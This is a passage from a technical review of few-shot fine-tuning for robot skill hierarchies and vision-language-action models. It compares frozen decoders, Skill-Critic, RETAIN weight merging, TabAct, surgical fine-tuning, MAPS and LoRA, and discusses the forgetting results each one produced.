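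Patacchiola and colleagues prefer to judge the methods by error, because a target policy can perform badly, and imitating it well would then lower the reward. That doesn't explain the drop in reward for this walker, whose target earned more than the untuned model.

The version with only its last layer tuned resembles a model with a high coverage error. Doubling the recordings from 25 to 50 lowered its error only from 0.028 to 0.023, and its reward stayed below half of what the untuned walker earned. The old features may have lacked what the new gait needed, leaving the walker with a poor mixture of the old and new gaits.

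Last-layer tuning often works well in image classification, and Patacchiola and colleagues suggest two reasons why their results differ. Their networks are shallow, so the early layers may learn features that suit only the original policy. Their pretraining data was also much less varied than the large image collections used to train most classifiers.

Neither explanation carries over directly to a skill hierarchy, because a last layer has to work with old features, whereas a top-level policy can learn new ones but has to act through old movements. The iMuJoCo results show that freezing the wrong part can hurt performance more than pretraining helps, but not how often a frozen skill decoder is the wrong part.

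### Giving the decoder more range

Pretraining a decoder with a wider range can reduce the coverage error without tuning it. DuSkill does this with a diffusion decoder, which kept most of its few-shot score on the hardest level while frozen.

Kim and colleagues also trained the top-level policy by reinforcement learning in the speed domain, with both decoders frozen. SPiRL-c and DuSkill both scored the maximum of 4.00 on familiar settings, but on level 3 SPiRL-c scored 0.36 and DuSkill 3.32. SPiRL-c had scored 2.87 on the same level after training on three demonstrations, so its frozen decoder could do far better than 0.36. Most of the shortfall must therefore have been learning error rather than missing movements, as reinforcement learning, which started from one demonstration, failed to find the right codes. DuSkill's advantage may come partly from making good codes easier to find.

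### Refining the skills themselves

Hao, Weaver and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Critic*, tune the decoder but penalise it for moving far from its pretrained behaviour. Both levels learn by reinforcement learning. The low-level policy π starts as a copy of the decoder and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\Big(r_t-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(a_t\mid s_t,z_t)\,\|\,p(a_t\mid s_t,z_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

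Here r is the reward, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The distribution p is a bell curve of width σ, centred on the action the pretrained decoder would have produced. Training adjusts the penalty weight α to keep the average divergence near a chosen target. The penalty lets new experience change a movement without erasing the old one, as with the 40% compromise in the cup example.

In a test on one corner of a track in the racing game Gran Turismo Sport, the pretraining data came from 40,000 deliberately slow drives. A fast lap needs sharper braking and steering than these drives contained, so tuning only the top level, which chooses among the skills already learned, could bring only limited improvement.

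| Method | Low-level skills | Time to finish (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| SPiRL | Frozen | 36.4 ± 0.9 |
| ReSkill | Frozen, with a trained network that corrects their actions | 29.9 ± 0.2 |
| Skill-Critic | Tuned, with a penalty for change | 27.2 ± 0.6 |
| The game's built-in driver | Hand-written rules | 26.1 |

ReSkill shows that a team can fix much of a coverage problem without changing the decoder's weights. It achieved about 70% of Skill-Critic's improvement over SPiRL by adding a correction to each action. But in two simulated mazes, ReSkill eventually stopped reaching the goal. The pretraining paths came from other, smaller mazes and contained only right-angled turns. SPiRL reached the goal along slow, jagged routes, while Skill-Critic learned to cut diagonally and follow curves.

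Performance depended on the strength of the penalty, which Hao and colleagues varied in one of the mazes by changing the width σ of the bell curve. A very narrow curve (log σ = −5) kept the low-level policy from improving, and a wide one (log σ = −1) let it lose its pretrained skills. An intermediate width (log σ = −3) worked best. When they replaced the penalty with a standard bonus for random actions, the policy explored badly.

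Hao and colleagues also trained the top-level policy alone for a million steps in the mazes and 500,000 in the robot-arm tasks before unfreezing the low-level policy. They skipped this stage in the racing task. The stage resembles probing before full tuning, which can reduce feature distortion, but they used it because the low-level policy learns partly from the top level's estimates of future reward, which are unreliable at first.

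Skill-Critic had a reward signal and a great deal of practice, so it could detect when a change to the decoder made performance worse. It therefore doesn't show that the same approach works with three demonstrations. With few demonstrations, old data can partly replace that feedback. In *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), a robot learned to pick up a soft sponge from ten new demonstrations. It succeeded in 5% of attempts when trained on those alone, and in 70% when training also used earlier demonstrations of picking up cubes. The experiment measures the value of related data and does not compare a frozen skill with a tuned one.

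### What to check before tuning

If success is low after top-level tuning, the decoder may lack a movement or the policy may lack data, and you can't tell which from the success rate alone. Ding and Wang, for example, froze their skill library and the image encoder, then tuned the router and action head on ten demonstrations of each new simulated task. The robot placed a block in 56% of attempts but covered a cup with its lid in only 19%. Covering the cup may have required a movement that the frozen parts could not support, or more than ten demonstrations.

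A top-level policy can usually memorise three demonstrations, so with a frozen decoder it should reproduce them closely if suitable codes exist. If the training error stays high after long training but falls quickly once the decoder can change, the frozen decoder is probably preventing a closer match.

An engineer can test the decoder more directly, without a top-level policy. They pass the demonstrations through the pretrained encoder and the frozen decoder, then compare the reconstruction error with the error on old recordings held out of pretraining. If the error is higher only where the demonstrator touches the top burner, the decoder probably can't produce that movement.

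The encoder may also be the cause, since it has never seen the new movement. To rule this out, the engineer can keep all the weights fixed and search for the code that best reproduces each stretch of movement. The search should stay near the codes seen in pretraining, because a long code can describe almost anything. FIST, for example, encodes ten actions with 128 numbers, which is enough to copy a movement in detail even if the decoder hasn't learned to perform it reliably.

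Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the robot will complete the task, because it measures the decoder only in the demonstrated states. The next step is to run the best codes on the robot, or in a simulator, and see how far it gets. If it repeatedly stops at the same object, as untuned FIST did, the decoder needs new data for that object. If it fails at different points, small errors are more likely to be carrying it away from the demonstrations. The engineer should also check whether the old recordings include similar positions, since a movement the decoder has learned can still fail in positions it wasn't trained on.

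If the tests suggest that the decoder can't produce a needed movement, the decoder has to change. Mixing old recordings into the training data should limit the damage to its earlier movements, and rerunning the reconstruction test on held-out old recordings will show whether it can still produce them.

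## Do today's large robot models have the same problem?

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output actions. A typical VLA has a vision encoder that turns the images into features, a language model that combines the features with the instruction, and an action expert that turns the result into movements. It has no separate policy that sends skill codes to a decoder, so tuning only part of it means freezing one or more of these three parts.

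After full tuning on 45 to 100 demonstrations, a VLA usually performs the new task well in the setting where people demonstrated it. It does much worse when the setting changes, and it loses some of its ability to do older tasks.

### Forty-five demonstrations of a new task

Yadav and colleagues tested this with π0, a VLA with about three billion weights. They trained it on 117 simulated household tasks from LIBERO, then tuned all its weights on about 45 demonstrations of one new task, such as putting two mugs on two plates. They repeated this for three new tasks. During tuning, they measured how often the model succeeded at the new task as demonstrated, at variations of it with objects moved, distractors added or the background changed, and at 20 of the old tasks.

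As tuning went on, the model got better at the new task and steadily worse at the old ones. After too much tuning, success on the new task also began to fall, even in the demonstrated setting. At every stage, the model did far worse in the changed settings than in the demonstrated one.

The recipe for full tuning does not seem to be the main cause. On the mugs task, Yadav and colleagues tried several learning rates and tested the model every 100 steps. A higher rate drove all three scores to nearly zero. Lower rates slowed the loss of old tasks but did not stop it, and they made the model worse in the changed settings. Yadav and colleagues tested full tuning more thoroughly than Kim and colleagues, who list only one learning rate for their Meta-World comparison.

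Yadav and colleagues attribute the losses to severe overfitting, which they think also leaves the model unable to recover from small mistakes. They did not record which states the robot visited, so they can't separate overfitting from covariate shift.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Their remedy, RETAIN, averages the model's weights before and after tuning:

$$\tilde\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}}$$

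Here θ_pre is the pretrained weights and θ_ft is the tuned weights. Setting α to 0 gives the pretrained model, and 1 gives the tuned model. The averaging needs no further training, and the merged model is no larger or slower than the original.

In the cup example, moving the old path only part of the way towards the demonstrations gave a lower error than either extreme. RETAIN makes a similar compromise, but it averages weights instead of movements, and the effect on movements is harder to predict. In the earlier linear example, full tuning taught the new action but shifted the action in the other state from 0.6 to 0.80. Averaging with α = 0.5 gives a decoder multiplier of 1.17 and a first policy weight of 1.00. This halves the unwanted shift, so the action in the other state is 0.70, but the action in the demonstrated state falls from the correct 1.6 to 1.17.

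In that example, averaging undoes about as much learning as damage. RETAIN's merged models did better, keeping most of their skill at the new task and handling changed settings better than the fully tuned models did. Yadav and colleagues write that they don't fully understand why, but they point to earlier research on image and language models, which found that models tuned from the same starting point often lie in one connected region of low error. Training tends to stop near the edge of this region, and averaging moves the weights towards its centre, where training error is slightly higher but error on new data is lower.

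Stopping the tuning early would not produce the merged model, which lies on the straight line between the weights before and after tuning. Tuning follows a curved path, since the researchers found that the weights changed in very different directions over successive blocks of 100 steps.

The RETAIN paper chose α by trying several values in one changed setting, then tested the best one in two others. In simulation, it tried nine values and chose one between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the task. On a real robot, it tried only 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and 0.5 was usually best. Choosing α this way requires building an extra test scene and running the robot in it, which gives RETAIN a small advantage over competing methods.

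### Wiping a whiteboard and racking plates

For the real-robot tests, Yadav and colleagues used a seven-jointed arm and π0-FAST-DROID, a version of π0 trained on a large private collection and 76,000 recordings from 564 scenes. They tuned it separately on about 50 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard and about 100 of putting a plate in a dish rack. The demonstrations for each task all came from one place, and the tests changed the background, the objects and the camera angle.

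The researchers compared RETAIN with four other methods: full tuning on the new demonstrations, full tuning on a mixture of new and old data, LoRA (which trains small matrices added to the frozen weights), and partial freezing. In the demonstrated setting, these four methods scored about 70–80%. In changed settings they averaged 30–50%, while RETAIN scored above 60% on the plates and close to 80% on the whiteboard. The researchers report an average gain of about 40% over the best earlier method, which appears to be a relative figure. Each score comes from only ten attempts per scene, with partial credit for steps such as picking up the eraser, so small differences mean little.

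Partial freezing meant freezing the language model. In this version of π0, the language model also produces the actions, so only the vision encoder could change. As in top-level policy tuning, the trainable part fed into a frozen part that produced the movements, but this did not protect the robot against changed settings. Freezing might still help in skill hierarchies, because a vision encoder has a different job from a policy that chooses skills.

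RETAIN also kept the old abilities. In 44 tests of other tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a marker in a cup, the merged models did about as well as the pretrained one. Mixing old data into the tuning helped further. Without merging, this usually protected the old tasks but did not reliably help with variations of the new one.

How the robots failed suggests that merging also helps them recover from mistakes. In unfamiliar settings, the fully tuned policies typically either completed the whole task or made no progress, and did not try again after a failed attempt. The merged policies usually completed at least part of the task and could retry. Sometimes they retried endlessly, as when one could not grip a green plate precisely. These are the researchers' impressions, and they did not count the recoveries.

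Merging helped more in changed settings when the base model had been pretrained on more data. The researchers tuned three base models on the plates task: one pretrained on 20,000 recordings, one on all 76,000, and one on those plus the private data. With the most data, the merged model did almost as well in changed settings as in the demonstrated one. In simulation, where the base model was pretrained on only about 5,300 recordings, the gains were smaller.

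### Which part needs merging?

Yadav and colleagues also gave the vision encoder, the language model and the action expert separate values of α. On the mugs task, the language model's value mattered most. In the best models, the language model's weights were 80% of the way to their tuned values, and the vision encoder and action expert were fully tuned. Across the three simulated tasks, merging only the language model worked about as well as merging the whole model.

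The action expert produces the movements, so it is the part most like a skill decoder, and it did best with its tuned weights. In the energy results of Kim and colleagues, by contrast, tuning the decoder appeared to do harm. The VLA had 45 demonstrations instead of three, which may have been enough to improve the action expert.

The results also suggest why freezing the language model was not enough. When it is frozen, the other parts have to do all the adapting. RETAIN adapts all three parts together, then moves the language model's weights part of the way back to their pretrained values.

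### A single demonstration

In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners* (2026), Xu, Cai and colleagues tuned two VLAs on one demonstration per task: π0.5, a successor to π0, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5. They first tuned both models on other tasks from LIBERO and Meta-World. They then tuned a fresh copy for 100 steps on each demonstration of a new task.

| Method | What changes after seeing the demonstration | LIBERO, success (%) | Meta-World, success (%) |
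|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no demonstration | Nothing | 26.7 | 2.4 |
| π0.5, one demonstration | All weights | 41.7 | 25.2 |
| GR00T N1.5, no demonstration | Nothing | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| GR00T N1.5, one demonstration | Action head and the layer feeding it | 40.7 | 43.5 |
| Copying the action from the most similar demonstrated image | No weights | 41.8 | 38.1 |
| TabAct, one demonstration | No weights | 62.7 | 49.3 |

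Both VLAs improved on every group of tasks, whereas tuning all of SPiRL's networks on one demonstration roughly halved its average score in the simulated kitchen. Gentler training may be part of the reason. For π0.5, Xu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000025, 400 times lower than the rate for SPiRL. Each step used two examples, so over 100 steps the model saw each moment of a LIBERO demonstration only once or twice. Learning rates for such different networks are not directly comparable, but these settings gave the model little opportunity to memorise the demonstration.

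GR00T gained more than π0.5, but this does not show that partial tuning is better, because GR00T is a different model, started near zero, and was trained with a learning rate up to 40 times higher.

The tests also don't measure most of the damage that Yadav and colleagues found. Xu and colleagues varied the starting positions in LIBERO but added no new backgrounds or objects. They also did not retest π0.5 or GR00T on the earlier tasks after tuning on the demonstration, so the models could have become worse at those tasks while improving on new ones.

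TabAct avoids the risk of forgetting because it never changes any weights. It uses TabICLv2, a model pretrained without robot data to fill in missing values in tables of numbers. Each moment of a demonstration becomes one row of a table, with 136 input numbers that summarise the camera images and the arm's position, and 26 output numbers that describe the next eight actions. When the robot acts, its current observation becomes a new row with the outputs missing, and TabICLv2 predicts them from the demonstrated rows. With five demonstrations, average success rose to 81.3% on LIBERO and 84.5% on Meta-World.

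The model's pretraining matters, because simpler predictors did much worse on the same LIBERO tables. Copying the nearest row scored 40.1%, and a linear model scored 16.8%. However, part of TabAct's lead over GR00T may come from how many actions each model performed before looking again. TabAct performed eight and GR00T performed one. When TabAct also predicted and performed one action at a time, it scored 43.3%, close to GR00T's 40.7%. The lead over π0.5 is harder to explain this way, since π0.5 performed five actions at a time and TabAct still reached 59.4% with four.

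TabAct has so far worked only in simulation, and it takes nearly a second to predict each set of eight actions. On one group of LIBERO tasks, which differ in where a bowl starts, the tuned π0.5 scored 56.9% and TabAct 42.2%. Even so, Xu and colleagues provide good evidence that a robot can do well from a single demonstration without tuning any part of its model.

### Do large models forget less?

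Two studies from March 2026 report that large VLAs forget very little when they learn one task after another. Both results depend on conditions that ordinary few-shot tuning lacks.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* found almost no forgetting in π0 and GR00T when the training data included some recordings of each earlier task. Small networks trained from scratch forgot much more under the same conditions. But without the old recordings, the VLAs forgot most of what they had learned.

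The other study, *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026), used no old data. The researchers trained a VLA with reinforcement learning and LoRA. On one group of LIBERO tasks, success on earlier tasks fell by only 0.3 points on average. It fell by 78.7 points when they switched to supervised training on demonstrations, and by 40.9 points when they kept reinforcement learning but trained all the weights.

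A test on real robots followed in May. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), Zhu, Hong and colleagues taught π0.5 five one-arm tasks in a row, with 500 demonstrations of each, and separately taught it five two-arm tasks in a row, with 300 demonstrations of each.

| Model and training | Average loss on earlier tasks (points) |
|---|---|
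| π0, demonstrations, no old data | 69.6 |
| π0, demonstrations plus old data | −0.7 |
| GR00T, action head only, no old data | 75.2 |
| GR00T, action head only, plus old data | 0.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, reinforcement learning with LoRA | 0.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, demonstrations instead of rewards | 78.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, reinforcement learning without LoRA | 40.9 |
| π0.5 on a real robot, one arm, no old data | 81.0 |
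| π0.5 on a real robot, one arm, plus old data | −1.5 |

A negative number means that the earlier tasks improved. The studies average over tasks in slightly different ways, so only the large differences are meaningful.

The real robot learned five one-arm tasks in sequence, without data from earlier tasks, and then averaged 31.4 out of 100 across all five. Separate models, each trained on one task, averaged 86.9. The robot learned each new task well, scoring 85 on the last one, but forgot the earlier ones. This happened even with hundreds of demonstrations per task, so a shortage of new data cannot be the main cause of forgetting.

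Zhu and colleagues conclude that simulated studies underestimate forgetting. The table only weakly supports this, because losses without old data were also around 70 to 80 points in simulation. Their warning applies more to the main results, which came from simulated tasks that resemble one another and may overlap with the pretraining data. But old recordings worked just as well on the real robot, and keeping 2% of them was enough to prevent any average loss.

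When Hu and colleagues trained all the weights with reinforcement learning, the model ended with an average success rate of only 7.3% across the tasks, and its success on tasks outside the training set fell from about 51% to zero. Training seems to have broken down altogether, which is a different problem from learning new tasks at the expense of old ones. The case closest to few-shot imitation used demonstrations instead of rewards, and there the VLA forgot badly even with LoRA.

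Hu and colleagues also tested RETAIN, using rewards instead of demonstrations. It forgot little, but it learned less than plain reinforcement learning with LoRA. Its final average on one group of tasks was 66.0%, compared with 81.2% for the plain method. The plain method barely forgot anything, so pulling the weights back towards their old values had little forgetting to reverse and mostly undid new learning.

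Large models may still have an advantage in how quickly they recover lost skills. In the *Surprisingly Resistant* experiments, π0 regained its best performance on a forgotten task in 6–10% of the original training steps, while a small network needed between a third and nearly twice the original number. Much of what π0 seemed to have forgotten was evidently still in its weights. This helps an engineer who can retrain the model on the old demonstrations, but a robot already at work will fail at the task until that happens.

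To find the source of the forgetting, the same researchers combined parts of π0 saved before and after it learned the next task. Pairing the newer vision encoder and language model with the older action expert hurt performance on old tasks more than the reverse. This fits the RETAIN result that merging mattered most for the language model. However, GR00T forgot severely even though its vision encoder and language model were frozen, so changes to the action head alone can also cause forgetting.

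### Losing the ability to answer questions

Turning a vision-language model into a VLA can destroy its ability to describe images or answer questions about them. The loss usually happens during training on large collections of robot recordings, so it doesn't show what tuning on a few examples would do.

In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), Yu, Lian and colleagues trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL on robot data. Its score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether particular objects appear in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would give a score of around 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have recognised the objects. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary question-answering data did not prevent the decline.

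Such a model can still control a robot. A VLA that Yu and colleagues built from Qwen3-VL in the usual way succeeded in 55.2% of attempts on four simulated tasks. But the lost knowledge may have been useful. When they added a frozen copy of the original vision-language model, whose features the trainable copy could use at every layer, success with the smaller model Qwen2.5-VL rose from 52.5% to 58.4%. The extra size alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because an ordinary VLA built from a version of Qwen2.5-VL with more than twice as many weights reached only 44.8%.

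In *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026), Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues tried to restore the lost abilities by merging two VLAs, π0-FAST and π0.5, with PaliGemma, the vision-language model both were built from. Simple averaging, which had worked for RETAIN, failed almost completely.

| Model | Questions about images, accuracy (%) | LIBERO, average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8 | 0 |
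| π0-FAST | 9.9 | 80.0 |
| Half PaliGemma, half π0-FAST | 21.7 | 0 |
| 10% PaliGemma, 90% π0-FAST | 9.0 | 11.7 |
| π0-FAST, learned merge | 28.9 | 71.4 |
| π0.5 | 8.2 | 91.3 |
| π0.5, learned merge | 48.7 | 90.2 |

The learned merge treats different parts of the change in each layer separately. Aissi and colleagues subtract PaliGemma's weight matrix from the VLA's and split the difference into simple components by singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum. The merged layer is then

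$$W = W_{\text{VLM}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\,\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top$$

Each component has a size σ_k and a direction given by the vectors u_k and v_k. The coefficient α_k, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that component to keep. The researchers train these roughly 380,000 coefficients to make the merged model match both PaliGemma's descriptions and the VLA's actions. With a single learned coefficient for each layer, π0.5 had an average success rate of only about 4%.

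The robot skills depended on many components. When the researchers kept only the 16 largest in each layer, the robot never succeeded, and it needed 1,024 to succeed more than 90% of the time. They learned the coefficients from LIBERO recordings and tested the robot skills mainly on LIBERO, so the method may work less well elsewhere.

Simple averaging probably works for RETAIN because its two models are much more alike than PaliGemma and π0-FAST. Both RETAIN models already control a robot, and they differ by a fairly short period of tuning. PaliGemma has never produced an action, and π0-FAST has had extensive robot training since the two diverged. Even with RETAIN, success on the new task fell to nearly zero when the merged weights were too close to the pretrained ones.

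## How do frozen layers, small adapters and added heads change the outcome?

Weight averaging undoes part of the change after full tuning, while other methods limit the change from the start. An engineer can freeze most of the layers, train a small adapter alongside the frozen weights, or leave the model unchanged and train a second network that corrects its actions. In all three cases, if the new part learns nothing, the old behaviour stays more or less intact. The methods differ in what they protect during training and in what they cannot learn.

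### Choosing which layers to tune

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tuned one block of an image classifier at a time and froze the rest. Each classifier had three or four blocks of layers followed by a last layer. They first trained it on a large dataset, then tuned it on a small set of images that differed from that dataset in some way.

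There were three kinds of change. The first corrupts the input, for example with blur or snow. The second, used in Living-17 and Entity-30, keeps the same classes but gives them different members, such as other kinds of vegetable. The third changes how features relate to labels. CIFAR-Flip reverses the ten class numbers, so that 0 becomes 9, and in Waterbirds and CelebA, a misleading cue such as the background stops predicting the label.

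| Dataset | No tuning (%) | All layers (%) | Best single part (%) | Which part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corruption) | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | First block |
| ImageNet-C (corruption) | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | First block |
| Living-17 | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 | Middle block |
| Entity-30 | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | Middle block |
| CIFAR-Flip | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | Last layer |
| Waterbirds | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 | Last layer |
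| CelebA | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | Last layer |

Tuning only the best part of the network beat tuning all of it every time, though often by only a point or two. The comparison also favoured the single part, because Lee and colleagues tuned each part separately and used extra labelled images from the changed task to choose the best one.

Compared with full tuning, tuning the wrong part loses much more accuracy than tuning the right part gains. In another test, the researchers added random noise to one part of a working network, then tuned each part in turn. When the noise was in the first block, tuning that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, while full tuning reached 87.8% and tuning the last layer only 33.7%. When the noise was anywhere else, tuning the damaged part and tuning the whole network came within a point of each other, while the worst part to tune gave between 27% and 37%. Last-layer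 tuning may have done poorly on the simulated walkers because the last layer was also the wrong part to tune.

In a test with 100 pictures of tissue from a new hospital, tuning only the layer that reads in the image gave 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for full tuning. In another test, with 62 satellite pictures of Africa, one for each class, tuning that layer raised the result only from 35.5% to 36.0%, while tuning the last three blocks gave 44.9% and full tuning gave 38.9%. On corrupted images, tuning the first block did at least as well as full tuning even with one picture per class, and its lead shrank as the number of pictures grew. So partial tuning can help most when data is scarcest, but finding the right part to tune also takes data.

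Lee and colleagues also tried to avoid the search for the best part to tune. For each group of weights, they divided the size of the gradient by the size of the weights, and they gave groups with a higher ratio a higher learning rate. This matched or beat full tuning on all seven datasets in a single run, but on most of them it did worse than tuning only the best single part.

### When the frozen layer comes last

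Kumar and colleagues' theorem about feature distortion doesn't cover a pretrained skill decoder, but Lee and colleagues prove a result for a trainable first layer followed by a frozen last layer, the same layout as a skill hierarchy.

One analysis uses a two-layer linear network that pretraining has fitted perfectly. Half of the new task's inputs are familiar, and the other half lie in a few new directions. With enough examples to cover those directions, tuning only the first layer reaches zero error on the whole task, while full tuning does not reach it at any point in training.

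The proof builds on the one by Kumar and colleagues. Some familiar inputs are perpendicular to all the fine-tuning examples and keep their old features, so the network gets them right only if the last layer stays the same. But except by coincidence, full tuning can't fit the new directions without also changing the last layer. For the same reason, tuning the decoder in the earlier linear example shifted an action that no demonstration covered.

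This is the closest thing to a proof that freezing a decoder can help, but it only applies when the network has a single feature, the labels contain no noise, and there are fewer examples than familiar input directions. The kitchen demonstrations probably don't meet the last condition.

A frozen last layer also has to suit the new task. Lee and colleagues describe a network whose hidden units output only positive numbers and whose last layer has only positive weights. If the last layer is frozen, training the first layer can't make the network output a negative number. Similarly, if a frozen decoder can't produce a movement, training the policy that controls it can't add that movement.

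If the pattern in images carries over to robots, a robot that must perform familiar movements in a new order should need its top-level policy tuned, since only the match between states and skills has changed, while one that must learn a new movement should need its decoder tuned. The kitchen tests with a missing object are consistent with this, but Lee and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

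### Holding some parts closer than others

Freezing a layer prevents it from changing at all. The method in *MAPS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets every layer of a vision-language-action model (VLA) change, but pulls some layers back towards their pretrained weights more strongly than others. The models have two vision encoders that feed a language model: DINOv2, which is strong on shape and depth, and SigLIP, which links images to words.

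Huang and colleagues first tried plain freezing while turning vision-language models into VLAs, using a different model on each of two benchmarks. The "changed" column covers new objects and surroundings, and the "new tasks" column covers LIBERO tasks outside the training set.

| Frozen part | SimplerEnv, trained tasks (%) | SimplerEnv, changed (%) | LIBERO, trained tasks (%) | LIBERO, new tasks (%) |
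|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 8.9 | 83.0 | 2.5 |
| Both vision encoders | 20.0 | 15.0 | 92.0 | 2.3 |
| DINOv2 | 30.5 | 33.6 | 89.0 | 3.0 |
| SigLIP | 31.0 | 29.7 | 73.0 | 1.0 |
| Early language layers | 0.0 | 2.2 | 91.0 | 4.5 |
| Whole language model | 0.0 | 1.2 | 29.0 | 1.5 |
| None, equal pull on every layer | 26.5 | 13.6 | 88.0 | 2.3 |
| None, MAPS | 30.0 | 35.8 | 88.0 | 4.8 |

Freezing the language model led to very poor performance, because the model had never produced actions and its frozen weights could not be trained to do so. Freezing only the early language layers gave the best result of any frozen setup on new LIBERO tasks, but the robot performed very poorly on SimplerEnv.

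MAPS numbers the layers from 1 to K, starting with DINOv2, then SigLIP, then the language model. After an ordinary training step has moved a layer's weights to θ̃, it applies

$$\theta \leftarrow \tilde\theta-\lambda_k\,r\,(\tilde\theta-\theta_0),\qquad \lambda_k=\lambda_{\max}\Big(1-\frac{k-1}{K-1}\Big)$$

Here θ₀ is the layer's pretrained weights, and r is the share of its current distance from θ₀ that the latest step added. The correction cancels a fraction λ of that added distance, from none at λ = 0 to all of it at λ = 1. It applies only at steps where the gradient indicates that moving back toward θ₀ would lower the loss. In tests on LIBERO, a λ_max of 0.5 worked best. At that setting, whenever the correction applied, it cancelled half of the added distance in the first vision layer and none in the last language layer. New parts, such as the action head, have no pretrained weights,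 so they train without the correction.

MAPS only slightly outperformed the best frozen version on each benchmark. Its success rate was 35.8% against 33.6% in changed SimplerEnv scenes, and 4.8% against 4.5% on new LIBERO tasks, where every method nearly always failed. Its advantage is that the same recipe worked on both benchmarks, while the best part to freeze differed between them. For a VLA that encodes actions differently, the gain in changed SimplerEnv scenes was only 1.5 points.

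Huang and colleagues trained one of the models on 600 demonstrations of four tasks with a real robot arm. MAPS raised success from 40.0% to 72.5% on those tasks, and from 22.5% to 52.5% when they changed the objects or the layout. Each figure comes from 40 attempts.

These results seem to conflict with those of RETAIN, where averaging the language model's fine-tuned weights with their values before fine-tuning helped most, and the vision encoder did best fully tuned. The results probably differ because RETAIN began with a language model that already controlled robots and needed only a small adjustment, whereas the one in MAPS had to learn control from scratch.

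### Adding a small adapter

An adapter leaves the pretrained weights where they are and adds new ones. In LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, a layer with weight matrix W becomes

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W is an m × n matrix, then B is m × r and A is r × n, where the rank r is a small number such as 16. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

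Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, and the model behaves exactly as it did before. If the adapter learns nothing, nothing is lost. Starting both at zero would also preserve the model, but then it could never learn. With G as the gradient for the combined matrix W′, the gradients for the two parts are

$$\nabla_B L = G A^\top,\qquad \nabla_A L = B^\top G$$

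When B is zero, A gets no gradient, so B moves first and A follows. If A were zero too, neither would ever move.

Once training has changed B, the layer adds B(Ax) to its output for every input x, which can alter the model's old behaviour. Only inputs with Ax = 0 are guaranteed to be unaffected. With rank 16 and 4,096-dimensional inputs, these form a subspace of at least 4,080 dimensions, but a real input rarely lies entirely within it. An engineer can still recover the original model by removing the LoRA adapter.

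An adapter's rank limits what it can learn. In CIFAR-Flip, reversing the ten class numbers means swapping five pairs of rows in the last layer, and each swap is a change of rank one. An adapter of rank 5 on that layer can reproduce the reversal exactly, but one of rank 4 generally can't.

A small adapter can still overfit. In the kitchen example with 750 state–action pairs, the adapter on that single layer would have about 175 trainable weights for each pair. A large model has hundreds of layers to adapt. The rank restricts the form of the change but not its size, and the frozen layers supply features detailed enough to distinguish one demonstration from another. LoRA did not prevent overfitting in the whiteboard and dish-rack tests, nor did it prevent forgetting when a VLA learned a series of tasks from demonstrations.

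### Does LoRA learn less and forget less?

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) is the standard early comparison of LoRA with full tuning for language models. In programming and mathematics, models tuned with LoRA at its usual low ranks learned the new subject less well than fully tuned models but kept more of their other abilities. Full tuning changed the weights by matrices with ranks 10 to 100 times higher than a typical LoRA adapter allows.

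Recent work on robots has mostly found the same trade-off. In *VLA-GSE*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with about four billion weights, into a VLA in several ways. In the LoRA version, they trained 2.6% of the model's weights, including all of a new action head. The first row below shows the average score on eight tests of answering questions about images. LIBERO-Plus repeats the LIBERO tasks with changes to the camera, lighting, wording and other conditions.

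| Test | Before robot training (%) | Full tuning (%) | LoRA (%) | VLA-GSE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | 78.4 | 42.0 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| LIBERO | – | 96.8 | 90.0 | 98.4 |
| LIBERO, long tasks only | – | 94.2 | 78.4 | 96.8 |
| LIBERO-Plus | – | 74.9 | 69.2 | 81.2 |
| Real robot, changed settings | – | 65.8 | 61.7 | 82.5 |

The model tuned with LoRA kept nearly all of its ability to answer questions. The fully tuned model lost almost half of that ability but controlled the robot better, including in changed settings, so keeping general knowledge about images is evidently not enough to make a robot robust.

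The real-robot row is the most relevant to few-shot learning, because each of its four tasks had only 70 demonstrations. Full tuning succeeded ten more times than LoRA over 240 attempts per method, but chance could easily produce that gap, so the row shows no clear difference between the two methods.

VLA-GSE, also a low-rank method, splits each pretrained matrix into components by singular value decomposition. The largest components initialize an adapter that is always on, and the next largest initialize seven others of the same rank. A router picks two of the seven for each input. Since these adapters don't start at zero, VLA-GSE subtracts their expected contribution from the frozen weights, so the starting model matches the original on average but not for every input. Starting the adapters at zero, as LoRA does, would make the match exact, but when Jiang and colleagues tried this, success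 on the long LIBERO-Plus tasks fell from 74.1% to 60.9%.

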